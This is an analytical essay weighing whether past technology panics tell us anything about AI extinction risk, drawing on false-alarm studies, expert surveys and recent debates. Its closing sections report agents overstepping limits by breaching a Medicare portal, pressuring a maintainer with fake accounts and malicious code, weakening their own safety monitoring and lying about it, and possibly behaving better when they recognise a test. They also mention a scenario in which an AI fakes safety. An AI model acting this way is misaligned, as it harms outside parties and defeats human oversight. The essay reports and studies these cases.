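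The count of four includes only false alarms that regulators acted on, so it is much too low as a measure of how often people raise them. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. By any ordinary standard it was a false alarm, and a harmful one, since many British parents stopped vaccinating their children. Most of Anslow's examples would be excluded for the same reason. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would rise to 15. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved harmless, it would be 47 of 88, so the share of false alarms could lie anywhere from 5 to 53 percent.

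The "real risk" verdicts can also be disputed. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks real when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner require high confidence before they call a risk unreal, but they don't set an equally clear standard for calling one real. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

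The publisher also had a point of view. The report's preface says "there is something profoundly wrong with the way we are living today", and the European Environment Agency's *Author biographies* describe its editor, David Gee, as a former director of the campaign group Friends of the Earth in the UK. The Scientific Alliance's review for Cambridge Network calls the whole report highly political, but the review also wrongly says the study left the verdict on the vaccine open, when the study found no support for a link with autism. The study still has value, but Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They counted mistakes under existing rules, so they can't say how many more there would be if regulators became more cautious.

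Two of Anslow's examples of harmful caution, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, are among the 88 cases Hansen and Tickner studied. Their study calls the evidence on the crops unsettled, a judgment the Scientific Alliance reasonably found hard to defend. The study has a better answer on nuclear power, whose decline Anslow blames on its opponents. By September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned plants, and fourteen months later they had delayed 122. Hansen and Tickner attribute the delays mainly to high building costs, expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity, and only partly to public opposition.

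One of the four accepted false alarms led to a precaution that killed people but may still have been reasonable. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. Scientists feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and the experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disease was at least five times as common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think it isn't obvious that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic might have killed. One adviser had suggested the cheaper precaution of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

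### Changes that later generations accepted

Whether a warning came true can also depend on who is judging. In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 argued that many old fears people now laugh at were accurate. Algon33 wrote that machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee shops did breed revolution, and books did make people worse at reciting epic poems from memory. In algon33's view, warnings about easier divorce and the acceptance of homosexuality also came true from the point of view of the people who gave them, though later generations stopped minding the changes.

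Calling these warnings "right" is a stretch, because the people who gave them predicted a disastrous change, and Algon's examples mostly show only that the change came. One reader pointed out that some of the predictions failed. For example, playing Dungeons & Dragons didn't turn children into satanists.

Still, Algon has found a weakness in the panic analogy. People who find an old fear funny today may be judging it by values that the feared change helped create. Someone who worries that AI will weaken independent thinking could argue that a generation raised with AI might not notice the loss. But the argument doesn't apply to the risk of extinction, because there would be no later generation to get used to it.

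### Whether earlier alarms predicted extinction

At a conference in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo dismissed existential risk from AI by saying that people had once considered everything "from trains to electricity" the end of the world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Guo rather than Anslow, checked whether this was true of the usual examples.

Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers insane, and some speculated in medical journals about an epidemic of "railway madness". This was a technology panic with medical support, but nobody thought trains would kill everyone. Early fears of electricity were often sensible. In 1889 a New York lineman, John Feeks, died in the overhead wires in public view, and people demanded that the companies bury the wires. Thomas Edison also spread fear of alternating current while selling a rival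 system. The post's author searched for predictions that electricity would end the world and found none. Nuclear power frightened many people too, but the author found no credible claim that civilian reactors would destroy humanity.

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, did inspire a fear of extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, saying it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. His qualifications were a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. Physicists examined the idea and agreed there was no danger. The post describes looking for similar reassurance from experts about AI and not finding it.

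The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the example people cite most. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that banks, power grids and other systems would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong. According to the post, this was because programmers had spent more than a decade repairing the fault, with help from a United Nations centre that tracked countries' progress. This explanation is mostly convincing, but some countries that spent far less also had little trouble, so part of the effort was probably unnecessary. By the end of 1999 governments were fairly confident because they knew how to fix the problem, whereas nobody has a comparably accepted method for making a superintelligence safe.

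The post covers only a handful of cases and relies largely on web searches and questions to a chatbot, so it can't establish that no earlier technology made experts fear extinction. It does show that Guo's remark was false as stated. It is also relevant to the strong form of the panic analogy, because experts' support would make an alarm about AI more likely to be true than the earlier ones.

### What AI researchers think

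Anslow disputed this point in 2023, objecting that only 3 percent of the experts contacted had answered the question behind Harris's figure. The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times. Grace, its lead researcher, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that the surveys give most questions to a random fraction of respondents to cover more subjects. A small number of answers therefore doesn't mean that everyone else refused. The 2023 survey had two kinds of question that mentioned extinction, and at least 95 percent of respondents answered some version of each.

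The later surveys were also much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The median respondent gave a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording. The next survey had 1,580 respondents. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of them put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. So Harris's claim, which Anslow had good reason to question in 2023, now has better support.

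Only 15 percent of the people invited in 2023 replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to take part. Grace thinks any such effect was probably small, because the invitation didn't reveal the topic and the team paid people to respond. Even if, implausibly, every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, half of the 2,778 respondents would still be about 1,400 published AI researchers who put it at 5 percent or more, and the man who sued over the collider had no comparable support from experts.

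Another objection is that the question was too vague to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, said it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. That is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of humanity. The surveys don't show that the experts are right, but they do show that many take the danger seriously, which is all the forum post's argument requires.

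Experts disagree about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have both warned that AI could be catastrophic, but LeCun isn't worried. Experts have also raised false alarms before, including the doctors who believed in railway madness and the scientists who voted unanimously in 1976 to vaccinate Americans against swine flu. Expert support makes a warning more likely to be true, but a sceptic who collected past alarms raised by experts would have a better argument than Anslow's.

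### A date for admitting error

McKenzie demanded that prophets of doom name a date for admitting error, and the forum post comes close to naming one. Written in early 2025, it says that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035, it would be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

Others have given later dates or none. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast false before 2043. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster. The forum author recognizes that people are right to distrust a prediction that can be postponed forever, but also that an honest forecaster may not know the date.

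Critics also say that AI safety advocates have already made predictions that failed. The author asked on Twitter for examples and received no specific forecast of catastrophe that had proved false. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of the author's followers already shared the author's views. Replies did point to proposals for strict rules on models that now look harmless. One think tank wanted heavy safety requirements for models above a threshold that existing systems had already passed. The author points out that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, but people who keep asking for emergency measures against harmless systems will still lose credibility.

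The ten-year limit only partly meets McKenzie's demand, because it applies to the arrival of a dangerous capability and not to the catastrophe itself. Suppose the capability arrives by 2035 and humanity comes through unharmed. How much that would discredit a warning depends on how confident the warning was. Someone who gave catastrophe a 10 percent chance expected survival with probability 0.9, and a sceptic who gave it 1 percent expected survival with probability 0.99, so survival would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If the first person had instead said 90 percent, the factor would be 9.9. McKenzie's demand is therefore fair to make of Yudkowsky, but survival would do little to discredit the typical researcher in Grace's surveys.

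## Whether autonomous, more-than-human AI has a precedent

Leaded gasoline, asbestos and nuclear weapons were all dangerous, but none of them could plan. People who think AI differs in kind from earlier technologies usually start from this. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier tools acted only when people used them.
2. AI agents choose their own steps, including some that nobody wanted.
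3. A system that planned better than people could anticipate their attempts to correct it and get around them.
4. People made earlier technologies safe by learning from accidents, and with such a system that method might fail.

If the argument is sound, we can learn little about AI from Anslow's record of harmless technologies, even if every story in it is true. Trains became safer because people survived the crashes and fixed their causes.

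The first step is too strong. A virus spreads without anyone using it, and automated trading programs probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. But regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, and the programs did not plan ways around them. Acting without a user therefore has precedents, but a machine that could outwit the people trying to correct it would be new, so most of the argument depends on the third step.

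### Soares on machines that nobody designed

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), which was not a reply to Anslow, he told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that modern AI systems are "grown rather than crafted". Programmers write the process that adjusts a system to fit enormous amounts of data, but they don't write the result and can't explain how it works. If an AI tries to escape during a test, they can't find the line of code responsible and delete it. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI instructed it to stop, but Soares said this largely failed.

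Soares also thinks that good behaviour in training proves very little, citing human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led early humans to eat well, but it later drew people to foods like Oreos. An observer who saw early humans reproducing successfully might have concluded that they cared about passing on their genes, but the later use of birth control showed otherwise. Soares suspects that today's helpful AI systems have "weird alien drives" that happen to make them helpful while they are weak. He argues that a much more capable system would use the world's resources for its own ends, and "we die as a side effect".

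This is itself an argument from precedent, and it relies on a single case. Unlike evolution, AI companies can notice an unwanted trait and train against it, though Soares thinks they do this badly.

Greenberg asked whether the better behaviour of newer models was a hopeful sign. Soares replied that a system with good motives and one with strange motives would both look better as they became more capable, so the improvement is no evidence either way. He thinks the strange cases are more informative, such as chatbots that encourage users' psychotic delusions even though the chatbots would readily agree that they shouldn't. That is reasonable, but if strange cases are evidence of bad motives, then finding fewer of them after looking just as hard must be some evidence against bad motives. Soares also concedes that AI systems that try to escape in the laboratory are not close to succeeding.

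### Wiener and Samuel

Anslow's best counterexample is the eminent scientist Norbert Wiener, who said much the same thing in 1959. In a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Wiener recalled the writer Samuel Butler's prediction in the 1860s that machines would evolve past people and rule them. According to Pessimists Archive, Wiener admitted that this hadn't happened but said it was different this time, because machines had advanced so far and so fast. He said that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," and he expected machines to outwit their owners as the philosopher slaves of ancient Greece had done.

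Wiener is a much better precedent than the teddy bear, because he was an expert talking about the same kind of machine and the same loss of control. Anslow ends the post by saying that "this time - like last time - it is different".

Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener at the time. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's reprint of Anslow's post, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, shows a 1960 newspaper page reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of "electronic brains" taking over.

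The reader who defended Wiener in the comments thought human-level AI was now near. "We've never actually been close to it before in history," the reader wrote. "But we are now." Wiener's warning was conditional. He said the catastrophe would come nearer if machines kept becoming more capable, and the computers of 1960 could not show whether he was right. But this defence would excuse every early warning, and Wiener believed something very close to "we are now" himself. A claim that the present is different from 1959 needs evidence from what the machines can do.

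Samuel's rule that nothing comes out of a machine that wasn't put in now looks true only in the sense that everything a trained system does comes from its data, training and computing power. People found the rule reassuring because it suggested that programmers would get only what they intended, but nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery. Trained systems can also produce knowledge that no person had. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. People had put a great deal of mathematics into the model, but not this disproof, which none of them had. Samuel could have noticed the problem from his own checkers program, which learned to play better than he did.

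Wiener did better, though not on everything. In an essay drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, he warned that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". Greenberg gives the example of an AI system that was told to score points in a racing game and went round in circles exploiting a glitch. Soares thinks chatbots have a further problem, because companies ask them to be helpful and get something slightly different. If so, Wiener was too optimistic in expecting machines to do as they were asked. His forecast of mass unemployment has not come true so far, and his claim about complete intelligence is still open because no machine has it.

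### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the fullest modern case against treating AI as new in kind. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they wanted an alternative to the "exceptionalism" of people who expect superintelligence.

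Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the idea of a system that out-plans everyone. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of their power from technology. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. So they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they expect the system alone to be far ahead on few real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Events could prove either prediction wrong, which makes this a much better argument than a general appeal to history.

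If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, controlling AI is mostly ordinary engineering. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable but want to stop those capabilities from turning into power. Operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and have it shut down safely when something goes wrong. Much of this is already routine in cybersecurity and in the design of dangerous machinery.

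Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to answer the worry about accidents. Owners of steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them pay for more of the harm they caused. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, which had a worse safety record and lost its license. New technology also takes time to develop and spread. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as well, which would give people time to find and fix its faults.

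Their argument has some large gaps. They exclude military AI and admit that a company whose AI ran almost every consumer device might "take down civilization with it". They see this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't support the strong form of the panic analogy, which places AI in the same reference class as earlier alarms. They say there is "no useful reference class" for the risk of an AI catastrophe. They use the history of steamboats to decide what regulators should do, not to calculate the odds of a catastrophe.

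The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Alexander and Kokotajlo, published a direct reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group says the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one survey found 76 percent of doctors already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. AI companies adopt their own new models fastest, and the group expects them to use AI to build better AI within two to ten years. The group thinks any list of things AI can't do will be out of date by then.

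The group sees no reason why ability should peak near the human level. Carefully selected amateurs eventually beat the professional pundits who might have seemed the best possible political forecasters in 1980, and teams with statistical tools did better still. The group also doubts that ordinary security would hold against a cleverer opponent, since even a spy agency with excellent computer security must worry about whether its staff are loyal. It accepts that controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, mainly because they give people time to find something better.

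The reply is right that Narayanan and Kapoor give little reason to place the limit so close to human ability. But a higher limit wouldn't by itself let AI defeat every control. To do that, AI would have to far outperform people even when they had help from other AI systems, so it would matter a great deal whether those systems could be trusted. Neither side's historical examples can settle this, because steamboat regulators never had to consider whether the technology itself might resist control.

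People also disagree about how to respond to a danger with no clear precedent. The AI Futures Project cites a March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, which described two views of the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. Others thought that the world rarely changes so quickly and doubted the worst forecasts, "even if they cannot exactly say why". The doubters reasoned as the panic analogy does, and they were wrong. The group admits that it could have chosen a failed alarm instead, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, but says its point is only that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if one were safe. The parallel with the virus is also incomplete. In March 2020 people were already dying in growing numbers, whereas the curves for AI measure its capabilities rather than deaths.

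*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, which also criticizes the word "normal," argues that if AI developed humanlike minds, people would have met nothing comparable since the Neanderthals died out. That would be unprecedented, but not necessarily a threat. The author would want to give such minds legal rights.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker, who had praised Pessimists Archive, argued with Alexander in the autumn of 2026 about whether "more-than-human" intelligence means anything. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous".

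Pinker first argues, in a passage Alexander quotes in full in his reply, that these stories treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. On this view, AI will be better than people at particular things, as many machines already are, and there will be no single point at which it overtakes them.

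Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it must stop just short of the human level. He cites research finding that mental abilities are correlated in people, other primates and rats, and says the same is true of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

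Alexander also reviewed Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at very simple sums, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". He made the same kind of mistake as whoever dismissed computing as a passing fad in the 1987 clipping in Anslow's archive. Professional forecasters made it too. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Anyone who uses past errors as a guide to AI has to count these underestimates as well as the false alarms.

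Pinker still has a good point about experiments. Reasoning alone can prove a theorem, but finding out whether a drug works requires testing it, so a system that reasoned better than any scientist might still have to wait for the results. Alexander's trend concerns intelligence, so it doesn't show that people would be unable to correct a more intelligent system.

In November, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligence pretends to be safe, cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), whose *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* is a mock verdict on the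 exchange, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". That is a fair complaint about their precision, but it applies equally to a figure close to zero. Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it.

### The evidence from 2026

By the autumn of 2026, little doubt remained about the second step of the argument. AI agents were taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and that one of the company's agents had broken into an Australian Medicare portal. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test,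 and said in its October report that no harm resulted.

Sceptics think these are ordinary failures. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, calls the danger revealed by the Medicare breach "mundane" and says AI companies are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Jerry Kaplan, who took one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and later founded several technology companies, holds a similar view. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He takes agents more seriously, and worries about cybersecurity and about who is liable when products cause harm. But he calls the idea that AI systems will realise they are being exploited and rise up "complete and absolute nonsense".

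Kaplan is right that nothing in the published incidents looks like an uprising, but this doesn't rebut Soares, whose argument doesn't require a machine to resent anyone. An agent that breaks into a government website because it pursues its task too aggressively is both an ordinary security problem and an example of a system choosing steps that nobody wanted.

The incidents don't show an agent that people tried and failed to stop. People discovered what the agents had done and studied it afterwards, which is how earlier technologies became safer. A list of discovered incidents can't include any that went unnoticed, but that is no reason to assume there were some.

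When the UK institute replayed the scenario in follow-up work, newer Anthropic models attacked less often, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if developers were learning from mistakes. The newer models' outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising a test, in which case it would be weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. These results provide some evidence of the difficulty Soares described.

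AI also produced more-than-human results in at least some fields in 2026. Besides the unit distance result, Williams lists thousands of previously unknown flaws that AI found in widely used software. Williams also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, has been doubling every three to four months. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, concludes that their best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will advance and don't dispute its direction.

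Still, mathematics and software are unusually favourable fields for AI, because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that AI could far surpass people at games such as chess, and their predictions were about elections and persuasion. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute those predictions, but it makes it harder to believe that people working with AI will always keep up with AI working alone.

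Two smaller incidents may matter more than the Medicare breach. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI's agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company did find out, so these agents were not beyond correction. Unlike steamboats, however, they interfered with their own oversight, and monitoring is one of the controls on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely.
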